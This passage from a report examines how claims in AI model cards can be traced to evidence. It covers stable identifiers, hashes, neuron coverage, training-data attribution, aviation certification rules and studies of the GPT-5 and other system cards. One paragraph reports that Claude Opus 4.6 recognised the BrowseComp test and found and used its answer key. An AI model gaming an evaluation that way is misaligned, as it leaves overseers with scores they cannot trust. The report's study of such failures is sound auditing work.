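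Alenezi treats every pass as a judgement from a limited sample. A check is sound at level *δ* if the probability of accepting a model that does not meet the requirement is at most *δ*. A developer who set *δ* at 5% would need far more than 30 melanomas to confirm that the gap was within 5 points. Recording the sample size and uncertainty beside each link would at least let readers see when a sample is too small to support a pass.

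Rewording a claim to make it testable can also hide a weakness. The claim about melanomas now refers only to the Westport photographs, and two runs support it. But Juniper is for family doctors, who use different cameras and see different patients than hospital dermatologists do. The meta-analysis of skin-lesion AI found the best performance in specialist settings and the worst with smartphones, so the two runs don't show how well Juniper works in family practice. An auditor could add a claim that Juniper performs as well there as at Westport, and the matrix would show no evidence for it.

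### How much work it takes

Few researchers have measured how much work this takes. Maffey and colleagues describe collecting evidence for each requirement as labour-intensive but give no figure, and Arief and colleagues did not measure how long writing the requirements takes. The most useful figure comes from Khuu and colleagues, whose two annotators identified claims in the 60-page GPT-5 card and then met with a third expert to agree on a final list of 74. The meetings took about 10 hours over three weeks.

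If all three attended throughout, that comes to 30 person-hours, or about 24 minutes per claim. At the same rate, agreeing on the 69 items in the median card studied by Toma and colleagues would take about 28 person-hours. This is a rough guide at best, because many items in an ordinary card are simpler than OpenAI's safety claims. It also leaves out the time the annotators spent reading the card and the work of finding internal records, which the researchers did not have.

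Linking could take longer than splitting, because the number of possible pairs is the number of claims multiplied by the number of items they could link to. Juniper has 6 claims and 18 runs, datasets and known limitations, which makes 108 pairs. A card with 69 claims and a log of 500 runs would have 34,500. Most pairs are plainly irrelevant, and simple rules can remove them, as they did in the car project. An LLM can then suggest links for people to check. Assembling the links takes little computing time. VNVSPEC did it for 10,000 requirements in about a tenth of a second.

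Coarser links would save work, but they may not help people find errors. In *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2022) built DocML, a tool that links sections of a model card to the code for each stage of building the model, such as cleaning the data or training. They gave 16 data scientists a card with three planted inconsistencies, without mentioning them. Out of 24 possible corrections in each group, the eight people assigned to use the tool made 9 and the eight without it made 10.

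The sample was tiny, the participants were new to the tool, and one of those assigned to it could not open it until near the end. The links did help with navigation. Most participants who had them used them to move between the card and the code, while several in the other group had to scroll to find the right passage. But a link from a whole section to a block of code does not show which sentence is wrong. Linking a single claim to a single result makes the two much easier to compare.

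It is easiest to record the link between a claim and its test when the test runs, but automation does not guarantee that this happens. The survey *AI-Driven Test Case Generation from Natural Language Requirements* (2026) found that systems in which an LLM writes the tests by itself kept no record of which requirement each test was for. With VNVSPEC, programmers record the link with little extra work by tagging the test with the requirement's identifier. This works only if the claim has an identifier and the identifiers of the model, the data and the test do not change.

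## Data, weights and tests without stable identifiers

A trace link needs something fixed at each end. Requirement R12 in the infusion pump's records will still be R12 next year, and the team can look up its old wording if someone changes it. Machine-learning projects often have nothing comparable. Between two versions of Juniper, the developer might raise the target score, filter the photographs again, retrain the model and change the definition of a blurred image, without giving any of these a new name or number.

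### What changes between versions

Many teams set their goal as a score to improve and never write out the separate behaviours they want. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (2025), in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, explain that the intended behaviour of a learned system emerges from its training and not from "shall" statements. A single score gives an auditor only one row to fill. If Juniper's only goal were to detect 90% of melanomas, the auditor would have no row for lesions under the nails or for darker skin, and the team could meet the goal while failing badly on both.

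Developers revise the data as they learn from each attempt. They remove duplicates, correct labels, and add pictures of whatever the last model got wrong. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a mismatch between this cycle and standards such as DO-178C, which call for a team to complete and document one phase of work before starting the next.

Retraining then changes the weights, the numbers inside a neural network that determine its output. It usually changes nearly all of them, so no part of the old model remains for the old links to point to. By contrast, when a programmer edits one function in the fuel monitor, the other functions stay the same and most of their links remain valid.

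Tests of language models are just as unstable, because a score depends on more than the questions. In *The Evaluation Differential*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026) include the instructions to the model, the format of the user's message and the available tools in a test's context. They cite work by the UK AI Security Institute on sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in which scores differed by 24 percentage points depending on whether the user's message was a question. If another LLM marks the answers, editing its instructions can also change the score while the tested model stays the same. An insurer that had recorded only "Harbour, 91%" could not tell whether a later change in the score came from the model or from the grader's instructions.

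### Hashes, versions and run numbers

The simplest stable identifier is a content hash, a short string computed from a file's contents. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 64 characters, and changing a single pixel in a photograph produces a completely different hash. If Juniper's developer records the hash of the weights with each evaluation run, anyone with a copy of the weights can check whether it is the version the developer tested.

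A hash does not show what a file contains or how it was made. A dataset's hash may also not cover all the data used in training. LAION-5B, for example, lists web addresses and captions for more than five billion images but does not include the images themselves. Two teams whose copies of the list have the same hash could still train on different images if they downloaded them a year apart, because some pages may have changed or disappeared in between.

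The file people use may also differ from the one the developer tested. A developer might compress Juniper's weights to fit on a phone, which changes the hash and perhaps the accuracy. For aircraft, Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects developers to document any such conversion and show that it does not degrade the model. People who can reach a model only through a website have no file to check and must rely on the version name the developer gives.

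Dataset versions are easier for people to use. A name like "Westport photographs, version 3" shows an auditor where a dataset belongs in a series, and a good version history records what the team removed and why. But someone can replace a few files and still call the result version 3. Storing a hash with each version makes such changes detectable. Even with a hash, nobody can repeat an old test exactly if the data no longer exist, for instance because a patient withdrew consent and the hospital had to delete their photographs, though the old result may still be correct.

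A fuller record would follow the data from their source. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) recommends recording who handled the data, when, and with which cleaning scripts, and adding hashes or digital signatures along the way. It acknowledges that work on a standard format is unfinished. For medical devices, IEC's *Artificial intelligence enabled medical devices* (2025) already provides a framework for managing training, testing and validation data, including versioning and traceability.

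Run identifiers serve the same purpose for tests. Experiment-tracking programs such as MLflow give each run a unique identifier and store its settings and results. For a language model, a useful record also needs the exact prompts, the tools, and the grader's version and instructions. Some of these may be outside the developer's control. If a supplier updates the grading model without changing its name, two runs with identical records can have different scores.

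Even a complete run record does not establish what a test measured. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had identified the test it was taking as BrowseComp, a test of web research, and had found and used the answer key. A record of such a run could list the right model, prompts and settings and still contain a score that partly reflected use of the answer key rather than skill at web research.

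### Numbered claims and data requirements

The claims need identifiers too, because people edit prose. If Juniper's developer moves the sentence about skin tones or merges it with another, a link to "paragraph 1, sentence 4" breaks. A registry avoids this by giving each claim a permanent number, such as C4, and storing its current wording, earlier wordings and status. If the developer drops C4 from the next card, the number stays in the registry, marked as withdrawn, so an auditor can ask why the claim was dropped.

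A claim can change meaning while keeping the same permanent number. Suppose C5 is the claim that Juniper detects at least 85% of melanomas in phone photographs, and the developer lowers the figure to 70%. The indoor test result of 74% would now support C5 instead of limiting it. The registry should therefore treat the new figure as a new version of the claim and flag all the claim's links for review.

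Known limitations could have numbers that several companies share. Sidhpurwala and colleagues at the software company Red Hat propose an "AI Safety Hazard" identifier modelled on CVE numbers, the public identifiers for software security flaws. With a shared number, two companies using the same model could tell that they were discussing the same fault, but only if someone had reported it.

Data requirements can also outlast any particular dataset. The template by Dey and Lee that underlies *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)* also gives each requirement an identifier and two kinds of trace link. A horizontal link leads to related items about the data, and a vertical link leads to the goal that the data should serve. One entry for Juniper might look like this:

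| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | DR7 |
| Type | Representativeness |
| Description | The training photographs include enough melanomas on darker skin |
| Evidence | A count of melanomas by skin type |
| Acceptance criterion | At least 500 melanomas on the two darkest skin types |
| Horizontal trace | DR3, on how dermatologists record skin type |
| Vertical trace | C4, the claim of equal accuracy on all skin tones |

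DR7 stays the same however often the team filters the photographs, and software can repeat the count each time. If a filter cuts the number from 520 to 310, below the minimum of 500, the team can see the failure before retraining the model. However, somebody had to choose that minimum, and a dataset can meet it without making the model equally accurate.

Labels need their own requirements. The DARS paper's example, for a self-driving car, is whether annotators should label a pedestrian's reflection as a pedestrian. Its template therefore has separate entries for ordinary cases, difficult cases and cases that annotators should exclude. The researchers tried the template on a car project and compared it with 18 known types of labelling error. They concluded that it addresses the causes of many such errors, but they call the evaluation preliminary.

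### One spelling correction and twelve suspect links

Hashes make it easy to find suspect links automatically. jamb's *Traceability Requirements* describes an open tool for medical software that stores a hash of the upstream item when someone links two items. If that item later changes, the stored hash no longer matches, and the tool marks the link as suspect until someone reviews and reconfirms it.

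Suppose Juniper's developer uses the same method, and a clerk corrects "Elmfeild" to "Elmfield" in the list of training photographs. The training program reads only the pictures and diagnoses, so the correction cannot affect what Juniper learns. But it changes the list's hash, and the company's software retrains the model whenever the hash changes. The new training run uses the photographs in a different random order, so the weights change too.

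All nine evaluation runs used the old weights. Juniper's matrix has 11 links between claims and runs, plus one between the claim about training photographs and the training log. One misspelled name makes all 12 links suspect. In a card with 69 claims and hundreds of runs, reviewers who faced this every week might well start confirming links without checking them.

A hash detects that the bytes have changed, but it cannot distinguish an important change from a trivial one. It also misses changes that leave the files alone:

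| Change | Does a hash change? | Could a claim become false? |
|---|---|---|
| A clerk corrects a hospital's name | Yes | No, unless the team retrains |
| The team retrains on the same photographs in a different order | Yes | Yes, though most results should barely move |
| The team removes 300 blurred photographs, most of them of darker skin | Yes | Yes |
| Dermatologists broaden the definition of melanoma, but nobody relabels the photographs | No | Yes |
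| New phones start sharpening pictures automatically | No | Yes |

Aviation has a more discriminating rule for the software tools that engineers use in certification. According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026), the standard DO-330 distinguishes three cases. If nothing has changed, the earlier approval stands. If only the tool's surroundings have changed, the applicant must show that the new ones are equivalent. If the tool itself has changed, an impact analysis determines which parts of the approval the applicant must renew. A change of any size matters only if it affects what the tool's output is supposed to prove. Zietsman uses the rule by analogy to promote a framework for documents such as an AI system's written instructions, but the rule also suits model cards.

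Under a similar rule, the developer would compute the hash from only the pictures and diagnoses, so the spelling correction would not trigger retraining. If the retraining had already happened, the team would repeat the nine runs and compare the results with the claims. For example, the share of harmless lesions cleared in the 2025 Westport photographs might fall from 82% to 79%, contradicting the card's claim of 80%. Software could confirm most of the other links, so people could focus on this one.

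### Cards and inventories written by software

Software that records the data, settings and results can also write part of the card. Hugging Face's Trainer, a popular program for training models, drafts a card that lists the base model, dataset, training settings and test results. These details come directly from the training run, which reduces the risk of someone copying a number from the wrong version.

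The same draft has headings for the model's description, intended uses and limitations, and data, with "More information needed" under each. The program can record that Juniper struggles under indoor lighting only if the script tests for it. A developer could also run such a test separately and leave the result out, in which case it would appear only in the separate log.

An AI bill of materials, the inventory that Erfan and colleagues studied, organises similar information for software to read. Two common formats for software inventories, CycloneDX and SPDX, added fields for AI models in 2023 and 2024. SPDX can record that a developer trained a model on one dataset and tested it on another. This trace link is useful, but it connects a model to a dataset rather than a claim to its evidence. An inventory could correctly list the Westport photographs as Juniper's test data without recording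 that accuracy on them varied by skin tone.

Inventories are most useful when one model is built from another. Suppose Juniper's developer fine-tuned another company's general image model, training it further on photographs from Northgate and Elmfield. The base model's card lists its training data only as "publicly available images". Juniper's claim that every training photograph came from the two hospitals would then be true only of the fine-tuning stage.

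The gap would also affect Juniper's scores. If Westport had once put its photographs online, the base model might have learned from the same images the developer later used as a test, and the 93% could be too high. Nobody could detect this from Juniper's own training log. An auditor also could not calculate the share of datasets disclosed, because nobody at Juniper's company would know the total.

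Hugging Face lets developers name the base model in a card's metadata, so an auditor can find that model's card. Recording the base model's hash as well would show which version the developer used. But if the base model's developer never published its data sources or known faults, that information is also missing for every model built on it. Device makers depend on their suppliers' fault lists in the same way. Fine-tuning can also weaken the base model's safeguards, so evidence for a claim about the base model may not hold for the fine-tuned one.

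### Why weights cannot be traced like code

Identifiers can connect a claim to the right data, model and test, but they cannot replace the link that an aircraft team makes between a requirement and the code that implements it, such as the lines that turn on the low-fuel light. Nobody can identify the weights that make Juniper equally accurate on all skin tones, because individual weights have no meaning that a person can read, and each may contribute to many outputs.

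This also removes the usual way of finding behaviour that nobody asked for. A skin-lesion classifier can learn to treat doctors' skin markings as a sign of cancer, because doctors tend to mark the lesions that worry them. Winkler and colleagues (2019) tested a commercial system on harmless moles before and after doctors had marked the skin with purple surgical ink, and the share it correctly cleared fell from 84% to 46%. Backward tracing could find the unwanted flight-time estimate in the fuel monitor because it was a separate function, but the skin classifier's response to ink comes from weights that also respond to many other things.

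Structural coverage fails for a related reason. The code that runs a neural network mostly repeats the same arithmetic with different numbers, so almost any photograph will execute all of it. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that one test case can achieve 100% coverage. An unexecuted line in the fuel monitor's code would have been a clue to a missing test or requirement, but Juniper's code would reach full coverage with the first picture, leaving no unexecuted lines to investigate.

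### Neuron coverage

Researchers tried to restore the clue by measuring neurons instead of lines of code. A neuron is a small unit in the network that combines several inputs into one number. Pei and colleagues introduced the measure in *DeepXplore* (2017):

neuron coverage = neurons whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test input ÷ all neurons

Pei, Cao, Yang and Jana (2017) found that ten randomly chosen inputs ran all the code in each network they studied but activated no more than 34% of the neurons. Neuron coverage, the share of neurons activated by a set of tests, could therefore still be increased after code coverage was complete. They used it to guide a search for new inputs and found thousands on which similar networks disagreed. Others proposed stricter versions, including one by Sun, Huang and Kroening (2018) that adapts MC/DC, the coverage criterion required for the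 most critical aircraft software.

Later work cast doubt on whether higher neuron coverage means better testing. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (Li et al., 2019) found no strong correlation between a test set's coverage and the number of misclassified natural inputs in it. Li and colleagues suspected that earlier successes came from searching for adversarial inputs, which are designed to fool a network, rather than from coverage. Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) found that tests generated to increase neuron coverage detected fewer defects, looked less natural and were more biased towards particular outputs.

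A low score is also hard to act on, because the tester can't tell which patients or photographs are missing from the fact that neuron 48,112 in Juniper never exceeds the threshold. In the fuel monitor, a tester who finds that no test runs the branch for readings that are too low knows which input to add. No measure of this kind has become an accepted counterpart to structural coverage.

### Tracing an output to its training examples

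Another approach skips the weights and asks which training examples were responsible for an output. Researchers call this training-data attribution. In principle the definition is simple:

influence of an example = output of the model trained on all the data − output of the model trained without that example

If Juniper had 40,000 training photographs, measuring this directly would mean retraining it 40,000 times. Koh and Liang (2017) showed how to estimate the answer for neural networks with influence functions, a technique from statistics:

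influence ≈ −(1/n) ∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here *n* is the number of training examples, *θ* the weights, *f* the output of interest and *L* the model's error on the training example *z*. The last term describes how that example affects the weights, and the first gradient describes how the output changes with the weights. The matrix *H* describes the curvature of the error over all the data as the weights change. It has one row and one column for each weight, so large models require heavy approximation.

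*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2021), by Basu and colleagues, found that influence-function estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deeper ones. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic applied an approximate version of the method to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. In the larger models, the most influential passages often shared a theme with the output, not just words. But the researchers were surprised to find that influence fell to almost nothing when the key phrases appeared in the opposite order.

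Ilyas and Engstrom, in *MAGIC* (2025), observe that for large networks, earlier estimates of the effect of removing training data often correlate only weakly with the actual effect of removing it and retraining. Their method comes much closer, but it calculates back through the whole training process for each output under study, so the developer must be able to repeat that process exactly. This is feasible for investigating a few important failures, but checking every statement in a card this way would take a lot of computation.

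A training example can influence a model's answer without being what an auditor would call evidence for it. Chang and colleagues (2024) studied how an 8-billion-parameter model learned facts from its training text. Ordinary keyword search was better at finding passages that stated a fact, while their attribution method was better at finding passages that affected whether the model gave it, and these were often different passages. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, uses a simpler method. It searches the trillions of tokens (pieces of text) in a model's training data for exact matches with its answer, usually within seconds. A match proves that the words were in the training data, but not that they caused the answer. The method also requires access to the full training data, which most large developers do not publish.

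Attribution has a more basic limit when the problem is missing data. Suppose Juniper's developer wants to know why the model misses melanomas on darker skin. An attribution method could rank the 40,000 photographs by their influence on one of the missed cases, and might turn up some wrong labels. But if the main reason is that the dataset contains too few melanomas on darker skin, the ranking cannot include the photographs that are missing. Checking a data requirement such as DR7 would reveal the shortage with a simple count.

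### What aviation bodies propose instead

Aviation regulators have also moved towards requirements on the data. EASA (2026) accepts that requirements for a whole system may not flow down to a learned model as they do to ordinary software, and that nobody can separate the model's behaviour from the data and training process behind it. Its guidance therefore adds "learning assurance", a planned set of checks that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process.

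Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the resulting development process as a W. Conventional projects follow a V, in which engineers work down from requirements to code and back up through tests. EASA adds another V for preparing the data, training the model and checking it. Developers must set requirements for the data's completeness, accuracy and labels, and verify that the data meet them. They must also document how each version of the model was produced, from raw data to finished weights. Another objective requires a quantified limit on how far performance might fall on new inputs.

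Engineers measure coverage of the operating conditions instead of code coverage. They first define the operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the model is supposed to work. For a camera system that finds runways, this might include three times of day, three kinds of weather and two runway surfaces, which makes 18 combinations. An empty combination is a gap, like an empty cell in a matrix.

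*Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) says the data need to be both complete, meaning that they span the combinations of conditions, and representative, meaning that they follow the expected distribution. A set of 9,000 runway images with 500 for each combination would be complete, but not representative if most landings take place on clear days. A random sample of real landings might be representative yet include no images of foggy nights. According to the paper, most research deals with completeness, and no comprehensive process yet satisfies EASA's demands for both.

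The number of combinations also grows quickly. Ten conditions with three values each produce 59,049, and a team is unlikely to have good data for all of them. Unlike structural coverage, this kind of coverage depends on people listing the right items. If nobody lists snow on the runway as a condition, coverage of operating conditions can reach 100% without any images of snow.

The FAA puts more weight on the finished model. It worries that the joint standard now in preparation emphasises the development process over evaluating what goes into the aircraft. It has described six characteristics from which applicants should derive requirements: precision, behaviour inside and outside the intended conditions, expected error, level of confidence, sensitivity to small changes in the input, and completeness of the data. Applicants must then provide evidence that the deployed system meets each requirement.

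Collins Aerospace has tried this approach with a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to pilots. The company chose it partly because the stakes were low, since the network belongs to level D and the pilot makes the decision. Collins gave the FAA an account of the network's design and operating conditions, its training data and its test results, much the same material as in a good model card. Unlike with a model card, the FAA and Collins then agreed in writing on what evidence would satisfy the regulations.

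None of these methods has yet replaced the whole chain from requirement to code. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* cites a review that found that no single certification method was sufficient at every level of criticality. Formal proofs, monitoring during operation and limits built into the surrounding system each met only some of the objectives.

### Where the aviation rules stand

EASA's guidance is well developed, but it consists of concept papers that set out what EASA expects from applicants while formal rules are in preparation. The second issue, from March 2024, covers AI that assists people or works with them under their oversight. EASA released a proposed third issue in June 2026 and accepted comments until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, as well as symbolic AI and advanced automation that may operate without a person present.

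EASA published the first formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 in response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had still not responded to them in September. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

The joint standard is also late. EUROCAE and SAE International, an American engineering standards body, are writing a single text, to be called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. In mid-2025, EUROCAE was aiming to publish it by the end of that year. By the time EUROCAE held an open consultation in August and September, a committee presentation from the two organisations gave a target of June 2026. The working group's page, *WG-114*, now lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December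 2026. Supporting information, examples of use and a paper on reinforcement learning are due in mid-2027.

Bezzecchi and colleagues reported in 2025 that the first edition would cover only levels C and D, because the committee had not agreed on guidance for levels A and B. EASA also planned at first to refuse applications that put machine learning in components at levels A and B. Aviation has so far responded to the missing link between requirements and weights by keeping learned models out of the most critical functions.

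## What tracing published model cards has found

Only a few researchers have traced the claims in published model cards, and they worked from public documents. They could check whether a developer had published evidence for a claim or covered a topic on an outside list. They were unlikely to find an unreported result without the developer's internal log.

### 74 claims in the GPT-5 card

The most detailed attempt is Khuu and colleagues' study of OpenAI's GPT-5 system card. They defined a claim as a statement about what the system can or cannot do, or about a threat that OpenAI had reduced. In a typical example, the threat is that the model leaks personal information, the remedy is better filtering of the training data, and the outcome is an improvement on earlier models. One annotator specialised in AI safety and the other in machine learning. A third expert, who worked on requirements and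 safety-critical systems, helped them agree on the final list.

OpenAI did not list requirements in the card, so for each of the 74 claims, the annotators wrote down the requirement that OpenAI seemed to be trying to meet. The third expert then helped them merge similar requirements, which left 22.

The researchers also had to decide what the card's terms meant. OpenAI had defined "deception" as an answer that misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions, but for "sycophantic behavior" they turned to Wikipedia. The team decided that a biased model need not be deceptive under OpenAI's definition, so they did not link the card's bias test to the requirement about deception.

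The number of claims per requirement varied enormously:

| Implied requirement | Claims | Evidence in the card |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no chemical or biological capability | 29 | Capability tests, safeguards, and red teaming, in which experts try to make the system produce harmful output |
| Fairness | 1 | The result of one benchmark |
| Support for many languages | 1 | A single item |
| Research into users' emotional dependency | 3 | No direct evidence, only a stated intention |

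These counts reflect how much OpenAI wrote about each subject, which is a poor guide to the subject's importance. Emotional dependency was the subject on which the card made a commitment but reported no results. In the month OpenAI published the card, the parents of a 16-year-old sued the company, alleging that an earlier version of ChatGPT had encouraged their son to take his own life.

The requirements are often weak. Nine of the 22 only compare GPT-5 with earlier models, whereas an aircraft team would need a fixed limit. For example, one requires GPT-5 to produce false information at a lower rate than its predecessors, which it could meet by improving from 30% to 29%.

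Some requirements may also misrepresent what OpenAI intended. One is that GPT-5 should "maximize its self-improvement capabilities within a defined scope", yet OpenAI tracks self-improvement as a possible source of severe harm. The requirement about chemical and biological capability is also doubtful, because OpenAI had decided as a precaution to treat its GPT-5 reasoning model as highly capable in this area and to rely on safeguards. Khuu and colleagues accept that they would need to interview the card's writers to find out whether the writers agree with the list.

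Many claims supported several requirements. Eight requirements, including those on jailbreaks, privacy and violent attacks, shared the same seven claims. Changing one claim could affect up to ten requirements, so a single edit in a tracing tool could produce ten suspect links.

The work would be much greater for some newer cards. Khuu and colleagues put the card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at more than 200 pages, compared with 60 for GPT-5's. At the same rate, it would contain about 250 claims, and agreeing on them would take over 30 hours of meetings.

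### What a diagram adds to a matrix

A matrix can link the fairness requirement to its benchmark result, but it has no place for the reason why that result is supposed to show fairness. Khuu and colleagues therefore drew justification diagrams, a format that Thomas Polacsek introduced in 2016, based on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument. A diagram has a conclusion at the top, evidence at the bottom, and between them a strategy, which is the method that connects the two. The fairness diagram has just three boxes:

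| Part | Content | What a reviewer could ask |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | GPT-5 is fair | Fair to whom, and in what respect? |
| Strategy | Test the model's biases with a benchmark | Is a good score on a bias test enough to call a model fair? |
| Evidence | The result on BBQ | Does BBQ include the groups and languages that matter here? |

Without the BBQ result, the strategy would have no support and the conclusion would not follow. A matrix would show that gap just as clearly, as an empty cell. The diagram is more useful when the evidence exists but is too narrow, because it gives reviewers a specific step to challenge. They still have to challenge it, since a complete chain of three boxes looks as convincing as a full row in a matrix.

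Diagrams are more helpful when a requirement has a lot of evidence. In a matrix, the requirement on chemical and biological capability would look by far the best supported, with 29 claims. Khuu and colleagues split it into a chemical branch and a biological one. The biological branch had three strategies of its own, concerned with whether the model gives people meaningful help with biological work, while the chemical branch had a single assessment against a threshold. Both also depended on OpenAI's safeguards, which accounted for half of all the evidence. If the safeguards failed, both branches would lose much of their support, and readers could not tell this from the count of 29 claims.

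The diagram also shows that the evidence does not match the requirement as the researchers wrote it. A safeguard that blocks dangerous answers is evidence that users cannot easily obtain them, but not that the model lacks the underlying knowledge.

These diagrams resemble the assurance case that Holloway and Graydon built for DO-178C, but are simpler. Engineers often draw such cases in Goal Structuring Notation, which has extra symbols for context and assumptions. OpenAI could have used these to record what it meant by "fair". Khuu, Lacroix and four colleagues argued for turning cards into diagrams in an earlier 2026 paper, *Model cards for responsible AI: Stop carding, start modelling*. It included a preliminary analysis of cards for OpenAI's GPT-OSS, Anthropic's Claude 3 and Google's Gemma 3N, and the team reports that its GPT-5 findings are consistent with that work.

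Anyone who draws a diagram for someone else's card risks adding reasoning that the developer never gave. On fairness, OpenAI had published only the benchmark's name and raw results, so the researchers wrote the strategy themselves.

### Results without an explanation

Developers often omit the reasoning even for their most serious safety claims. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* examined claims about biological weapons and cyberattacks in reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. OpenAI concluded that its o3 model was only "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. But o3 matched or beat human experts on three of the four biology tests, and OpenAI did not explain why those scores indicated safety or which scores would have changed its conclusion. Anthropic gave thresholds for many of its tests but mostly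 did not explain what they meant or which ones its conclusion depended on.

A matrix would link each of these conclusions to a real test result, but in a diagram the box for the strategy would be empty. The review is one critic's reading of selected claims, so it does not show how common the problem is.

The same review describes how Meta ruled out dangerous cyber capabilities in one of its models because of low test scores. Other researchers repeated the tests with better prompting and tools, and the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. According to AI Lab Watch, the model did not have dangerous capabilities, but Meta's tests had not shown this.

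One remedy is the "claim inventory" that Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) propose in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* for papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. For each safety claim, authors would give its scope, the material needed to check it and any uncertainty caused by restricted access or changes to the model. For example, to check a claim that outside experts found the model gave no significant help with weapons, a reader would need the test procedure, the threshold for "significant" and the reason for choosing that threshold. The researchers report that developers almost never publish the procedure or the reason for the threshold, but this is their own summary and they give no count.

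### Topics that the card never raises

Khuu and colleagues inferred the requirements from the card, so a subject that OpenAI never mentioned could not become a requirement, and its absence could not be counted as a gap.

Tracing can make a model card look better when it discloses less. If OpenAI had left the BBQ result out of the card and never mentioned fairness, the list would have 21 requirements instead of 22, and one of the two with the least support would be gone. Likewise, the researchers noticed the lack of evidence on emotional dependency only because OpenAI had disclosed that it was working on the problem.

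The team used one outside list, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's risk taxonomy, which sorts AI risks into seven domains and their subdomains. More than a quarter of the 22 requirements concerned privacy and security, while only one concerned misinformation. The researchers suggest that this imbalance may point to gaps, but the percentages depend partly on how they merged the requirements. They kept jailbreaks separate from prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a document or web page hijack the model. Combining the two would have lowered the share for privacy and security without any change to the card.

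The taxonomy would be more useful as a checklist. Khuu and colleagues used it to classify the requirements they had found, and at least one fell in each of the seven domains. An auditor could instead start from the subdomains and look for empty ones. The domain "Socioeconomic and Environmental" has three requirements, about public release, self-improvement and continuous monitoring, and none of them concerns the environment. The subdomain for fraud and scams is also empty. Neither is necessarily a fault, because the taxonomy is a general list of AI risks, not a list of what a system card must contain. Someone would have to decide which subdomains apply to a chatbot before calling an empty one a gap. The 43 ethical requirements that Puhlfürß and colleagues compiled come closer to such a list because they were written for model documentation.

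A list written for one kind of test can reveal much more specific omissions. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM, a reporting standard that sets out what readers need to know about a chemical or biological test, to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two analysts assessed most of the tests independently, all three authors settled disagreements, and the companies could object before the team finalised its judgements.

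Between them, the three reports at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria, but none met the other seven. No report included a sample question from a test, a full account of how the developer had prompted the model, or a description of what results would have led to a different conclusion. Individual tests usually met far fewer criteria than the reports did together. For example, no test in the Gemini report met more than five, even in part.

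Two of the omissions changed how the results looked. The Gemini report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The experts had taken one of the tests in a harder format, though.

The o3 report gave o3 and its predecessor o1 the same score, 59%, on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, which suggested no progress. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which created the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model must find every correct answer, and on that version o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader who traced the claim of no progress to its evidence would have found a real result, but also needed to know that OpenAI had used the easier format.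 One of STREAM's criteria covers this detail.

Chemical and biological risk was also the subject with the most claims in the GPT-5 card. The two studies examined different cards, but together they suggest that a card can cover a subject at length and still omit what a reader needs to judge it. STREAM covers only benchmarks in this area, and Reed and colleagues examined three reports from early 2025. Their impression is that reporting has become more detailed over time.

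### Gaps that another document fills

An auditor who reads only the card can also conclude that evidence is missing when it was published elsewhere. The missing evidence on emotional dependency is a partial example, because the original card is still incomplete even though OpenAI later published some evidence. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), published in October, more than two months after the card, added test results on unhealthy emotional reliance. The tests compared the 15 August version of ChatGPT's default model with an update released on 3 October. OpenAI then made such tests part of its standard checks before release, beginning with the GPT-5.1 card.

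*ES-Trace*, by three researchers at Concordia University in Canada, measured how often this happens in 26 code-writing models from ten publishers. The researchers looked for information on 20 aspects of ethical sourcing, such as licences, consent, energy use and the pay of people who label data. They then followed the references in each card to technical papers, dataset cards, code repositories and pages about the publisher, for a total of 77 documents.

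An LLM scored each document on each aspect by answering five yes-or-no questions. The first was whether the document mentioned the aspect, and the last was whether it provided something a reader could verify, such as a figure or a link. The score was the number of consecutive yes answers, from 0 to 5. A high score means that the publisher disclosed specific information, which may reveal poor practices such as low pay.

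| Documents included | Mean score out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Model card only | 1.77 |
| Plus the publisher's own documents listed in the card's metadata | 2.58 |
| Plus the publisher's own documents linked in the card's text | 2.71 |
| Plus documents by other organisations | 2.82 |

The researchers took the highest score from any document, so adding documents could never lower the result. The number of complete gaps is more informative. With the cards alone, 55% of the combinations of model and aspect had no evidence, compared with 34% with all the documents. Nearly four in ten of the apparent gaps therefore had evidence in other documents. Most of the gain came from references in the metadata, which software can follow automatically.

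All 26 cards lacked the carbon emissions field that Hugging Face provides. For 19 of the models, the researchers found nothing on emissions in any of the documents, but some of the missing information was available outside the cards. The technical paper for the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, reports 131 megawatt-hours of energy for the main stage of training and about 52 tonnes of carbon dioxide. A tool that generates AI bills of materials found this paper but still listed the energy figure as missing, because it recorded the reference without reading the document.

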